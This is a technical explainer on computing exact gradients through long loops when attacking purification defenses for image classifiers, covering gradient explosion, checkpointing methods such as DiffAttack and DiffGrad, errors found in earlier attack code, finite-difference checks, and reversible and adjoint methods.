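The step-by-step rescaling that prevents underflow in a contracting loop also prevents overflow in an expanding one. Without it, a gradient that doubles at each step exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, after about 128 steps. In 16-bit arithmetic the limit is 65,504, which a doubling gradient exceeds after about 16 steps. The gradient then becomes infinite, and later operations can turn it into an undefined value.

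Rescaling a gradient does not help if its direction is useful only over a tiny distance. Long products of Jacobians also distort the direction. If the same two directions are stretched by 2 and by 1.5 at every step, after 50 steps the ratio of the second component to the first has fallen by a factor of about 1.8 million. The gradient at the image then points almost entirely along the fastest-growing direction, unless the classifier's loss ignores that direction completely. An attack that needs the slower direction gets almost no information about it.

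Gradients can also explode without a loop, through a single numerically unstable division. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense from 2018, randomly sets some of each layer's values to zero and scales up the rest. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it, the gradients exploded because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero. The derivative of $1/p$ is $-1/p^2$, so $p = 10^{-6}$ already produces a factor of $10^{12}$. The original evaluation used only a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues fixed the instability and summed gradients over ten random draws at each step, which cut accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. A more careful calculation can remove this kind of explosion, but not the growth in the logistic map, which is a property of the function itself.

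### Gradients through chaotic simulations

The best measurements of this problem come from work outside adversarial attacks. Metz and colleagues studied programs that simulate a process over many steps and whose parameters are tuned by gradient descent. The parameters enter at every step, as the image does in an input-injected loop, and their gradient contains the same products of Jacobians.

Metz and colleagues ran one test on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk. A network controls the robot and chooses its movements partly at random. All calculations used 64-bit numbers. With few simulation steps, the loss changed smoothly as they shifted the network's parameters along a line, but with more steps it became jagged. Averaging the loss over random draws smoothed it, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

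This growth makes the error much harder to average out. If each extra step doubles the typical error of a single gradient, it quadruples the variance, and therefore the number of runs needed to average the error down to the same level. Ten extra steps would require about a million times as many runs.

To find the cause, Metz and colleagues compared the robot's network at its original starting point with a version whose parameters were all multiplied by 0.01. The Jacobians of the shrunken version had many eigenvalues close to 1, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, and its gradients stayed under control. The original version had many eigenvalues larger than 1, and its gradients exploded. So a loop can be well behaved at one parameter setting and chaotic at another. In a second experiment, on networks trained by a learned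 optimizer, the loss was flat and well behaved along many randomly chosen directions. The team picked the example in their plots from ten candidates to show the instability, so it is little evidence of how often the instability occurs.

The team tried many combinations of learning rate and clipping strength on the robot, and none produced positive performance. Cutting the backward pass into shorter pieces worked only when their length fell within a narrow range.

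Metz and colleagues also show why an estimate without gradients can be steadier. They took the loss

$$l(x) = 0.1\sin\left(\frac{xw}{\pi}\right) + \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^2 + 0.1$$

and averaged it over random shifts of $x$. Raising $w$ makes the ripples narrower but no taller. The slope of the ripples grows in proportion to $w$, so the variance of the averaged gradients keeps rising. An estimate built from values of the loss is hardly affected, because the ripples never change the loss by more than 0.1. The drawback for images is that such estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

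*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) found the same crossover on a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. As the simulation got longer, the variance of gradients through the simulator grew larger than that of gradient-free estimates. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, recommends comparing the two variances at the simulation length in use. In its own experiment, gradients varied between runs, but it does not conclude that the system was chaotic because it had not measured a Lyapunov exponent. Likewise, noisy-looking gradients alone do not show that a defense is chaotic.

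### Purification at the edge of chaos

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, presented chaos as one reason why their defense worked. They trained an energy-based model, a network $U$ that gives each image a number, its energy, which is low for natural-looking images. To purify an image, the defense repeats the Langevin update

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k,$$

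which moves the image towards lower energy and adds fresh random noise $Z_k$. The step size $\tau$ is 0.01 and the loop runs for 1,500 steps. An ordinary classifier, trained without attacked images, then averages its scores over 150 purified copies.

Without purification, PGD cut this classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to zero. With purification, accuracy was 84.12% on clean images and 54.90% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The attack used a simple form of BPDA that replaced the purifier with the identity function in the backward pass. It averaged 15 random draws at each of 50 steps and restarted five times. Purification loops of 100 steps or fewer gave almost no robustness.

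Hill and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that a long random walk erases the effect of its starting point, including the attack. Without the energy term, 1,500 rounds of noise would typically change each colour value by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1500} \approx 0.39$, twelve times the attacker's budget. The energy term keeps the image recognisable for long enough to classify it.

The other explanation is that the loop is chaotic. Hill and colleagues varied the strength of the noise and found that the largest Lyapunov exponent was about zero for weak noise and positive for strong noise, with the defense's own setting just past the transition. They argued that the loop magnifies each change the attacker makes, so that attack gradients carry no useful information, and suggested other chaotic transformations as possible defenses. But magnifying the change only makes the search for an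 attack harder, whereas a loop that erased it could make the classifier robust. If the magnified change reaches the label, the classifier becomes easier to fool.

A later evaluation with exact gradients supports this doubt. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) backpropagated through all 1,500 steps on 510 CIFAR-10 images, and robust accuracy fell to 6.08%. Hill had helped design the defense.

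They had to change the energy network first. The Jacobian of one Langevin step is

$$J = I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}H,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the energy. The original network used leaky ReLU activations, which are straight lines joined at a kink. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so $J$ is simply the identity. The exact gradient through all 1,500 steps then equals the crude BPDA gradient that Hill and colleagues had already used, and an attacker gains nothing by computing it.

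This also complicates the argument from chaos. A product of identity matrices neither grows nor shrinks, so the original defense's gradients could not explode inside the loop. Two copies of an image can drift apart only when they fall on opposite sides of a kink, where the slope of the energy jumps, and a derivative doesn't capture such jumps. The attacker's difficulty was therefore closer to shattered gradients than to exploding ones.

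Du and colleagues retrained the energy model with a smooth activation that has useful second derivatives, so their comparison of 6.08% with the original 54.90% is between two different models. The smooth model's accuracy was 49.80% under their BPDA attack and 6.08% under the full-gradient attack. The original model's accuracy under the same BPDA attack was similar, at 53.50%, so it is probably just as weak against the full gradient.

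The full gradient's success also suggests that the smooth loop expands slowly, at least in the directions that affect the classifier's output. An exponent of 0.003 per step would make a gradient about 90 times longer over 1,500 steps, which an attack could easily tolerate. At 0.01 the factor would be about 3.3 million, and PGD would probably overshoot as it does on the logistic map.

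## Exact gradients by unrolling the whole loop, with checkpointing

The attack that cut the smooth Langevin purifier's accuracy to 6.08% differentiated through all 1,500 of the purifier's steps. In principle, an attacker can unroll any loop whose steps are differentiable, though memory is the main obstacle. The resulting gradient is exact apart from rounding. If the defense is random, the gradient is exact for one particular set of random draws.

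### What full unrolling has to store

To differentiate a step, software needs the intermediate values from the step's forward pass, which it stores in a computational graph. One step of a diffusion purifier runs a neural network with tens of layers, so its graph holds every layer's output. Unrolling 100 steps means keeping 100 such graphs in memory until the backward pass has used them.

Kang and colleagues measured memory use on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, comparing their method with that of Blau and colleagues (2022), who built the whole graph at once and attacked purifiers of only about 14 steps. The memory needed to build the whole graph grew in proportion to the number of steps, and 30 steps no longer fitted on an RTX A6000, a graphics card with 48 GB. The graph of a single step therefore takes very roughly 0.1 GB per image. At that rate, 100 steps take 10 GB for one image, and a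 gradient averaged over ten noise draws takes 100 GB.

Larger images, such as those in ImageNet, need far more memory. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked ImageNet purifiers while holding the graph of only one step at a time, and a 40 GB card still fitted no more than eight purified copies of an image. That is up to 5 GB per copy for one step, so unrolling all 150 or so steps of that purifier could take up to 750 GB per copy.

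Some researchers have therefore avoided the full gradient. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), Yang, Cao and colleagues wanted to alter photographs so that nobody could train an image generator to imitate them, even after purifying the photographs first. They judged direct backpropagation inefficient because the graph was deep and the generator needed a lot of memory, so they attacked the purifier's individual denoising predictions instead.

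### Checkpointing, step by step

Checkpointing stores a few states of the loop and recomputes everything else when the backward pass needs it. With 100 steps and every tenth state stored, it works like this:

1. Run the loop forwards without recording a graph, and save the states $z_0, z_{10}, \dots, z_{90}$ along with the final state $z_{100}$.
2. Give $z_{100}$ to the classifier, compute the loss, and backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient with respect to $z_{100}$.
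3. Load $z_{90}$ and run the last ten steps again, this time recording their graph. Backpropagate through them to get the gradient with respect to $z_{90}$, then delete the graph.
4. Load $z_{80}$ and do the same for the ten steps before, and so on until the gradient reaches $z_0$.

The attacker now needs memory for ten states and ten step graphs, instead of the 100 step graphs that full unrolling needs. Checkpointing adds one forward pass, which brings the total to 200 runs of the step. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the whole gradient takes about a third longer.

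How many states to store depends on their size. Suppose a state takes $s$ bytes and the graph of one step takes $c$ bytes. With $k$ stored states, a loop of $T$ steps needs

$$k\,s + \frac{T}{k}\,c$$

bytes, which is smallest when $k = \sqrt{Tc/s}$. If a state and a graph are the same size, the best choice is $k = \sqrt{T}$, or ten for a loop of 100 steps. This is the square-root rule that Chen and colleagues made popular in deep learning with *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016).

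Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther had earlier worked out the optimal schedule for when memory can hold only a fixed number of states and one step graph. It reuses the storage of states it no longer needs and recomputes some steps more than once. With room for ten states, a loop of 100 steps runs the step 222 times without building a graph and 100 times with one.

A purifier's states are small enough to store all of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers of four bytes each, so one state takes 12 kB and all 100 states fit in 1.2 MB. The graph of one step is about 8,000 times larger than a state, so the formula gives $k \approx 900$. Since there are only 100 states, the attacker should store every one. Each step is then its own segment, and the computer holds only one step's graph at a time.

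| Method, for 100 steps | States stored | Step graphs held at once | Approximate memory per CIFAR-10 image | Forward runs of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | none separately | 100 | 10 GB | 100 |
| Every tenth state | 10 | 10 | 1 GB | 200 |
| Every state | 100 | 1 | 0.1 GB | 200 |
| Griewank and Walther, ten states | 10 | 1 | 0.1 GB | 322 |

Storing every state still takes little memory for longer loops and larger images. The 1,500 states of the Langevin purifier take 18 MB. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels takes 0.8 MB, so 150 states take about 120 MB, which is little next to a step graph of several gigabytes. But a recurrent classifier's state can include the features of several layers, which may take nearly as much memory as the step graph, and then the choice of checkpointing schedule matters.

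### DiffAttack and DiffGrad

Kang and colleagues applied this technique to attacks on diffusion purifiers in 2023, and claim to have been the first to do so. Their segment-wise method stores every intermediate image as the defense adds and then removes noise. It then rebuilds the graph of one segment, backpropagates through it, frees the memory and moves to the preceding segment. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, and the running time was comparable to the older method's.

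Checkpointing made full-gradient attacks feasible on purifiers that work in discrete steps. Other teams had attacked these purifiers with BPDA because the full gradient needed too much memory. On one such purifier for CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255, BPDA left 75.00% robust accuracy and DiffAttack left 54.69%. Not all of the 20-point gain comes from the full gradient, because DiffAttack also adds a second loss at intermediate steps.

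Kang and colleagues reported a similar gain for DiffAttack against DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to a diffusion time of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is pure noise, and removes it in 100 steps. The original evaluation used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation, and found 70.64% robust accuracy. DiffAttack lowered this to 46.88%, but Kassis and colleagues say it still used the adjoint method for this defense. If so, the result is not evidence for checkpointing.

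Kassis and colleagues wrote their own gradient module, DiffGrad, as part of a toolkit called DiffBreak. They presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and revised the paper in February 2026. Like DiffAttack, DiffGrad stores every state and rebuilds one step at a time. To pass the gradient back through a step, it multiplies the step's output, entry by entry, with the gradient $g_{t+1}$ that has arrived from the later steps, adds up the products, and differentiates this one number:

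$$g_t = \nabla_{z}\,\langle F(z),\, g_{t+1}\rangle\,\Big|_{z=z_t} = J_t^\top g_{t+1}.$$

Here $g_{t+1}$ counts as a constant.

For a loop that starts from the input, nothing more is needed. In an input-injected loop, DiffGrad also keeps a running total $r$ of the image's direct contributions to each step. With $A_t$ and $B_t$ as the derivatives of step $t$ with respect to the state and the image, each backward step computes

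$$g_t = A_t^\top g_{t+1}, \qquad r \leftarrow r + B_t^\top g_{t+1},$$

and the gradient at the image is $r$ plus whatever reaches it through the starting state. The recursion that Kang and colleagues give has only the first half of this, because it passes the gradient from each state to the one before and never directly to the image.

DiffGrad also processes many noise draws at once. On a 40 GB A100 card, one attack iteration against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 seconds with either one or ten noise draws, and 53 seconds with 128. Running 128 draws one after another would take 36 minutes. Even with ten draws in parallel, 100 attack iterations on one image take 28 minutes, which helps to explain why Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images.

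### How exact gradients came out wrong

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step repeats the first. Kassis and colleagues found several ways earlier code broke this rule or left out part of the gradient.

One source of error is the diffusion time, which the network inside a purifier receives as an input because it has to remove different amounts of noise at different times. Many researchers run such loops with torchsde, a library that converts the starting time into its own number format before counting down from it. If the checkpointing code counts down separately with ordinary numbers, rounding makes its times drift away from torchsde's. Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image, using the same random draws with and without correcting this mismatch. The relative error, which is the length of the difference between the two gradients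 divided by the length of the correct one, passed 90% at a diffusion time of 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one, but an error of 100% doesn't show this. A gradient of zero would have the same error, and so would one that points in the right direction but is twice as long, which sign-based PGD would treat as correct. The error is also surprisingly large, since a shift in the last digits of the time should hardly affect a smooth network. Perhaps some part of the code turns the small shift into a large one. For example, a program that stores 0.099 as 0.09899999, multiplies it by 1,000 and cuts off the decimals gets step 98 instead of step 99. They also infer, without showing it case by case, that several earlier attacks relied on torchsde.

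Random noise causes a different problem. A plain diffusion purifier computes each new state as

$$z_{t+1} = m(z_t) + \sigma_t\,\xi_t,$$

where $m$ is the denoising calculation, $\xi_t$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The derivative with respect to $z_t$ does not contain $\xi_t$. An attacker who has stored every state can therefore use different noise in the second run and still get the right gradient. This stops being true if only every tenth state is stored, because new noise would lead to different states in between, and the Jacobians would belong to a path that the defense never took. Some purifiers also use random numbers inside the calculation of $m$ itself, and then the noise matters even when every state is stored. DiffGrad saves the seed of its random number generator and replays the same noise.

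Even without random noise, the second run can differ slightly because the GPU software may choose a different algorithm for the same convolution. Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of $7.28 \times 10^{-5}$ from this source, which dropped to exactly zero once they fixed the algorithm. An error that small could flip the sign only of gradient entries already close to zero.

The most serious omission concerns guided purifiers, which keep the cleaned image close to the one that arrived. GDMP, a guided purifier from 2022, does this on CIFAR-10 by purifying each image four times, with 36 steps each time. Every step also moves the state so as to reduce its distance $D$ from the input:

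$$z_{t+1} = m(z_t) - \lambda_t\,\nabla_z D(z_t, x) + \sigma_t\,\xi_t,$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets the strength of the guidance. Since $x$ appears in every step, the guidance turns a loop that starts from the input into an input-injected loop. Code that backpropagates only from state to state misses all the direct contributions. The guidance term is also a gradient already, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. Software for automatic differentiation doesn't keep the information for these by default, and treats the guidance as a constant.

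A loop over a single number shows how much can go wrong. Let the denoising calculation multiply the state by 1.1, let the guidance pull it back towards the input with strength 0.4, and start from the input:

$$z_{t+1} = 1.1\,z_t - 0.4\,(z_t - x) = 0.7\,z_t + 0.4\,x, \qquad z_0 = x.$$

After 100 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to $x$ depends on which parts of the guidance the attacker differentiates:

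| Treatment of the guidance | Derivative after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Differentiated in full | 1.33 |
| Differentiated with respect to the state only | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Treated as a constant | 13,781 |

An evaluator who got the second result might wrongly report that the defense has a vanishing gradient, and one who got the third might wrongly report an exploding gradient.

On GDMP, Kassis and colleagues found a relative error above $10^4$ for a single pass of 36 steps when they left out the guidance gradients. An error this large means that the incomplete gradient was far longer than the correct one, as in the last row of the table. Their explanation, that the missing paths dominate the gradient, cannot fully account for this, because leaving out a dominant part gives an error of around 1 unless the missing and remaining parts nearly cancel. Most likely the guidance keeps the states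 from drifting apart, and a calculation that treats it as a constant omits this effect.

Kassis and colleagues found another fault in the code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purifiers. The attack ran the purifier forwards in steps of one size, but computed the backward pass for steps twice as long, using the states from the shorter steps. At DiffHammer's own settings, the relative error was about 100%.

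### Testing a gradient against the loss itself

To verify DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues checked that every state recomputed during the backward pass exactly matched the stored one. This catches errors in the clock, the noise and the convolutions, but it cannot detect a missing path. In the single-number example, all three calculations go through identical states, but only one gives the right derivative. For the guidance gradients, Kassis and colleagues rely on their derivation of the formulas.

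A finite-difference test covers this gap, because it uses nothing but values of the loss. The tester picks a direction $d$ and a small number $h$, evaluates the loss a little to either side of the image, and compares the slope with the computed gradient $g$:

$$\frac{L(x + h\,d) - L(x - h\,d)}{2h} \approx g \cdot d.$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss of the whole defended classifier at $x$. In the example, the outputs at $x + 0.001$ and $x - 0.001$ differ by 0.00267, and dividing by 0.002 gives 1.33. The two incomplete calculations don't match this value.

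Both evaluations of the loss must use the same random draws. If the loss varies by 0.1 from one draw to the next and $h$ is 0.001, using different draws would add an error of about 50 to the estimated slope. If $h$ is too large, the loss curves noticeably between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding error dominates the estimate. For a loss near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding contributes an error of at least $3 \times 10^{-5}$ at $h = 0.001$ and 0.3 at $h = 10^{-7}$. It therefore makes sense to run the test in 64-bit arithmetic and to try several values of $h$, because a reliable estimate stays the same over a wide range of them.

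Testing along the computed gradient itself makes the expected slope as large as it can be, so the comparison is easy to read. But the test would pass even if the code had left out a part of the gradient perpendicular to the rest. A random direction would expose the missing part, although the slope along it is typically about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). Testing along both the computed gradient and a handful of random directions takes little time.

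A loop of two or three steps is also a useful first test, because full unrolling then fits in memory and its gradient should match the checkpointed one up to rounding. This comparison won't reveal a path that both versions omit, so it complements the finite-difference test.

The finite-difference test can fail even when the code is correct. In a strongly chaotic loop, there may be no $h$ that is both small enough for the loss to be nearly linear and large enough to avoid rounding error. In the original Langevin purifier, which has kinked activations, the exact derivative omits the jumps at the kinks, while a finite difference includes any jump between its two points. The disagreement then shows that the exact gradient is a poor guide for an attack, even though the code computes it correctly.

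Finite differences could in principle replace backpropagation altogether, but one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 runs of the purifier, two for each number in the image. At the speed Kassis and colleagues report for batches of 128, those runs would take about 21 minutes, compared with 17 seconds for backpropagation.

### What the corrections changed

*DiffBreak*'s most quoted CIFAR-10 result is a drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05% at a budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues had reported the higher figure in a 2025 paper, also using a full gradient, and both figures come from purifying each final attacked image once. The attacks differed in more than their gradients. Kassis and colleagues averaged each gradient over 128 noise draws, compared with the 10 to 20 they describe as usual in earlier work. But they ran only ten attack iterations, while earlier studies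 ran up to 100.

A second comparison with Liu and colleagues is closer to like-for-like. Kassis and colleagues repeated that team's stricter test, which used 20 attack iterations, ten noise draws per gradient and 20 purified copies of the final image. The attack counted as successful if any copy was misclassified. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 56.25% with the earlier gradients and 30.86% with DiffGrad, while GDMP's fell from 40.97% to 10.55%. With 256 images, chance would typically shift such figures by up to three points, far less than either gap.

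Kassis and colleagues also reran three attacks under a worst-of-ten rule, where an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels all ten purified copies correctly at every stage of the attack. The earlier figures come from the DiffHammer study.

| Attack (robust accuracy under worst-of-ten) | DiffPure, earlier code | DiffPure, DiffGrad | GDMP, earlier code | GDMP, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
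| Plain full gradient | 36.91% | 17.19% | 31.05% | 7.03% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 27.54% | 7.81% |

In the first row, the attack algorithm changed along with the gradient, because the DiffHammer study used PGD and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack. The other two rows are better evidence of the gradients' effect, because Kassis and colleagues reimplemented the same attack strategies on top of DiffGrad. Robust accuracy still fell by more than half in those rows.

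When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with BPDA, they lowered robust accuracy to 32.81%, compared with 36.91% for the supposedly exact gradient in the older code under the same rule. BPDA also did better on GDMP, with 27.73% against 31.05%. The different attack algorithms may explain part of this, but an exact gradient that does worse than a crude substitute is worth checking with finite differences.

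Kassis and colleagues say they found faults in all previous checkpointing implementations, which seems too strong. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) had also attacked DiffPure with a checkpointed full gradient, using 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws per step. On 512 images and over three runs, they reduced its robust accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original evaluation. Doubling the steps or the noise draws made no real difference. Their classifier was larger than the one behind the 48.05%, and they ran many more attack steps, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But an implementation with a badly wrong gradient is unlikely to have lowered the accuracy this much. Theirs may have avoided that problem because they used a version of DiffPure with whole-numbered steps, which has no fractional time values to drift.

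Their experiments also help show whether DiffPure's long loop makes it look more robust than it is. They replaced its sampler, the rule for removing noise, with one that adds no fresh noise along the way and can take fewer, larger steps. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with a single step, and stayed between 41% and 43% for the lengths in between. If vanishing or exploding gradients had weakened the attack on the long loop, the 100-step version should have looked more robust than the one-step version. For this purifier at least, the full gradient seems to remain useful over 100 steps.

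### MimicDiffusion

The largest correction concerns MimicDiffusion (2024), a purifier that uses the input only as guidance. It generates a new image from pure noise, and the guidance steers that image towards the input's content. This was meant to keep what the classifier needs and remove the attack. The paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 92.26% with a larger one.

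In this design, the image affects the loss only through the guidance. An attacker who treats the guidance as a constant gets a gradient of exactly zero, even though changing the image changes the output. Kassis and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the original evaluation never computed a meaningful gradient. With the guidance gradients included, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 2.73% for the first classifier and 4.3% for the larger one.

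Those figures overstate the effect of the gradient because the evaluation rules changed as well. Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image 128 times and counted a single wrong label as a success for the attack, while the original evaluation was far more lenient. They also report accuracy under a majority vote over the 128 copies, which was 25.78% for the first classifier and allows a rough comparison with the original rules. Images that survive the vote could have the correct label on every copy, and the rest could have it on at most half. A single purification would then give the right label at most $0.258 + 0.742 \times 0.5 \approx 63\%$ of the time. At least about 30 points of the fall from 92.67% therefore come from the stronger attack and not from the stricter count.

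## Rebuilding states backwards: reversible steps and adjoint equations

Checkpointing stores some states and recomputes the rest. An attacker can instead store only the final state and rebuild each earlier state from the one after it, just before the backward pass needs it. Memory use stays constant however long the loop runs. Reversible networks do this with steps that have an exact inverse. The adjoint method treats the loop as a differential equation and solves it backwards in time. Both work poorly when the loop contracts, because removing differences between states also removes the information needed to reverse the loop.

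### Steps with an exact inverse

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, built an image classifier out of blocks that split their input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compute

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small networks. Subtraction recovers the input:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2).$$

$F$ and $G$ don't need inverses, because both directions only evaluate them forwards. Suppose $F$ squares its input and $G$ triples it. The input (1, 2) gives $y_1 = 1 + 2^2 = 5$ and $y_2 = 2 + 3 \cdot 5 = 17$. The reverse step recovers the second entry, $17 - 15 = 2$, and then the first, $5 - 4 = 1$. This works even though squaring sends 2 and −2 to the same number.

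During the backward pass, the program rebuilds the input of one block, backpropagates through $F$ and $G$ at the rebuilt values, and moves to the previous block. Evaluating $F$ and $G$ again adds about 33% to the arithmetic of ordinary backpropagation, the same overhead as simple checkpointing. Gomez and colleagues' reversible networks matched the accuracy of ordinary networks to within half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The rebuilt states were slightly wrong in 32-bit arithmetic, but the angle between the resulting gradient and the gradient from stored states stayed small throughout training.

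There is no strong reason to expect these errors to grow, because the block preserves volume. Each of its two updates shifts one half of the state by an amount that depends only on the other half, so the block's Jacobian has determinant 1. If the block shrinks some directions, it must stretch others, so it can never be contractive.

An attacker also cannot redesign the defense, and most steps do not have this form. Some have no inverse. Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019), in *ANODE*, give the example of the step $z - 3\max(0, z)$, which sends both −2 and 1 to −2, so the earlier state cannot be recovered from the result.

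### What a contracting loop loses

Consider the step

$$z_{t+1} = 0.8\,z_t + 0.2,$$

which pulls every state towards the fixed point 1. Its inverse is $z_t = (z_{t+1} - 0.2)/0.8$, so each backward step multiplies any error by 1.25. Undoing 100 steps multiplies it by about $5 \times 10^9$. This turns the usual 32-bit rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ into an error of about 300. With 64-bit numbers the error after 100 steps is only about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but it reaches 1 after about 165 steps.

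Without the constant 0.2, the loop would shrink every state towards 0. Dividing by 0.8 a hundred times would then recover the start quite well, because floating-point numbers keep their relative precision even when they are tiny. The constant makes the example more realistic, because the states of a real defense settle on images or features, not on zero.

*Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) describes how rounding interferes with reversal in networks that read a sequence one item at a time. At each step, the network multiplies every number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1, which lets it forget old information, and then adds new information. If the computer keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, multiplying by 1/2 drops the last binary digit, which can't be recovered from the result. The resulting errors grow exponentially as the computer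 reverses more steps.

They first tried removing the multiplication, so that the network never forgot anything. These networks could run backwards exactly, but they failed at the trivial task of repeating each item of a sequence one step later. Running such a network in reverse reproduces the entire input sequence from the final state, so the final state has to contain the whole sequence, which is impossible for a network of limited size once the sequence is long enough.

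Their second solution keeps the multiplication and saves the lost digits in a buffer. Multiplying by $r$ adds about $\log_2(1/r)$ bits to the buffer for each number at each step. This cut the memory for stored states by a factor of 10 to 15, with accuracy close to that of ordinary recurrent networks on most of their language tasks.

By the same formula, a loop with factor 0.8 loses about 0.32 bits per number per step. After 100 steps the loss is about 32 bits per number, so the buffer would be as large as one complete 32-bit state. A defense that erases an attack has to lose information this way, and an attacker who wants to reverse it exactly has to save the lost information.

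### The adjoint equation

Write the rate of change that a neural ODE computes as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z, t),$$

and let $z(T)$ be the state that the solver reaches from the starting state $z(0)$. Consider one short step of length $h$, which takes $z(t)$ to $z(t) + h f(z(t), t)$. Let $J(t)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to $z$. The Jacobian of the step is then $I + hJ$. If $a(t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z(t)$, backpropagation through the step gives

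$$a(t) = a(t+h) + h\,J(t)^\top a(t+h).$$

Rearranging, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero gives the adjoint equation,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -J(t)^\top a(t), \qquad a(T) = g,$$

where $g$ is again the gradient at the final state. Solving this from time $T$ back to time 0 produces $a(0)$, the gradient at the starting state. In an input-injected version, where $f$ also receives the image $x$, the gradient has a further part,

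$$\int_0^T \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a(t)\, dt,$$

which is the continuous counterpart of the running total in DiffGrad.

The matrix $J(t)$ depends on the state at time $t$, so the backward solver needs that state as well. The adjoint method, which Chen, Rubanova and colleagues brought to deep learning in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), rebuilds the state instead of storing it, by solving the original equation backwards from $z(T)$ alongside the adjoint equation. Where the forward equation contracts, $a(t)$ shrinks on the way back, like any gradient through a contracting loop, and is easy to compute, but the rebuilt state moves away from the true path.

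Gholami and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of solving an equation backwards with $dz/dt = -100z$. A simple solver handles the forward direction easily, but going forwards and back over one unit of time takes about 200,000 steps to keep the error to 1%. With −10,000 in place of −100, reversal is impossible in 64-bit arithmetic, because the final state is so small that the computer stores it as zero. They also ran an image forwards and then backwards through a single layer with random weights. The reconstruction looked nothing like the original, and a solver that adjusts its step size did no better.

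*Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for the error in the rebuilt starting state. The formula multiplies the small error from each solver step by the sum or difference of a matrix and its inverse, where the matrix describes how the rest of the forward path stretches small changes. If the path shrinks changes in one direction by a factor of a billion, the inverse stretches them by the same factor.

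The method extends to stochastic equations, which have random noise in every step:

$$dz = f(z, t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dw,$$

where $w$ is a continuous random walk and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. As long as $\sigma$ doesn't depend on the state, the adjoint equation stays the same, for the reason already given for plain diffusion purifiers. But the backward solver has to replay the same random walk in reverse to rebuild the states.

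### Differentiating the solver or solving another equation

The classifier receives the solver's output, not the exact solution of the equation, so an attacker needs the derivative of the steps the solver took. The adjoint equation instead gives the derivative of the exact solution, and the two derivatives can differ even without rounding error.

The double-well loop from the section on contraction shows by how much. Its step, $z + 0.1(z - z^3)$, is what Euler's method, the simplest solver, does with the equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ and a step length of 0.1. For the starting point 0.02 and 100 steps, four calculations of the same derivative give four answers:

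| Calculation | Derivative of the final state |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the 100 solver steps | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Adjoint equation, Euler's method, stored states | $0.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Adjoint equation, Euler's method, rebuilt states | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Exact solution of the differential equation | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Only the first is the derivative of the loop the defense runs. The second uses the right states but evaluates each derivative at the wrong end of the step. Gholami and colleagues show the same error with a single Euler step from $z_0$ to $z_1$. The correct factor is $I + J(z_0)$, but the adjoint method uses $I + J(z_1)$, which evaluates the derivative at the step's output instead of its input.

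In the third calculation, the backward solver starts at the correct final state but arrives at 0.053 instead of 0.02, an error larger than the usual attack budget of 0.031. The derivative is about 50 times too small because the rebuilt path spends more time in the well, where each step shrinks differences.

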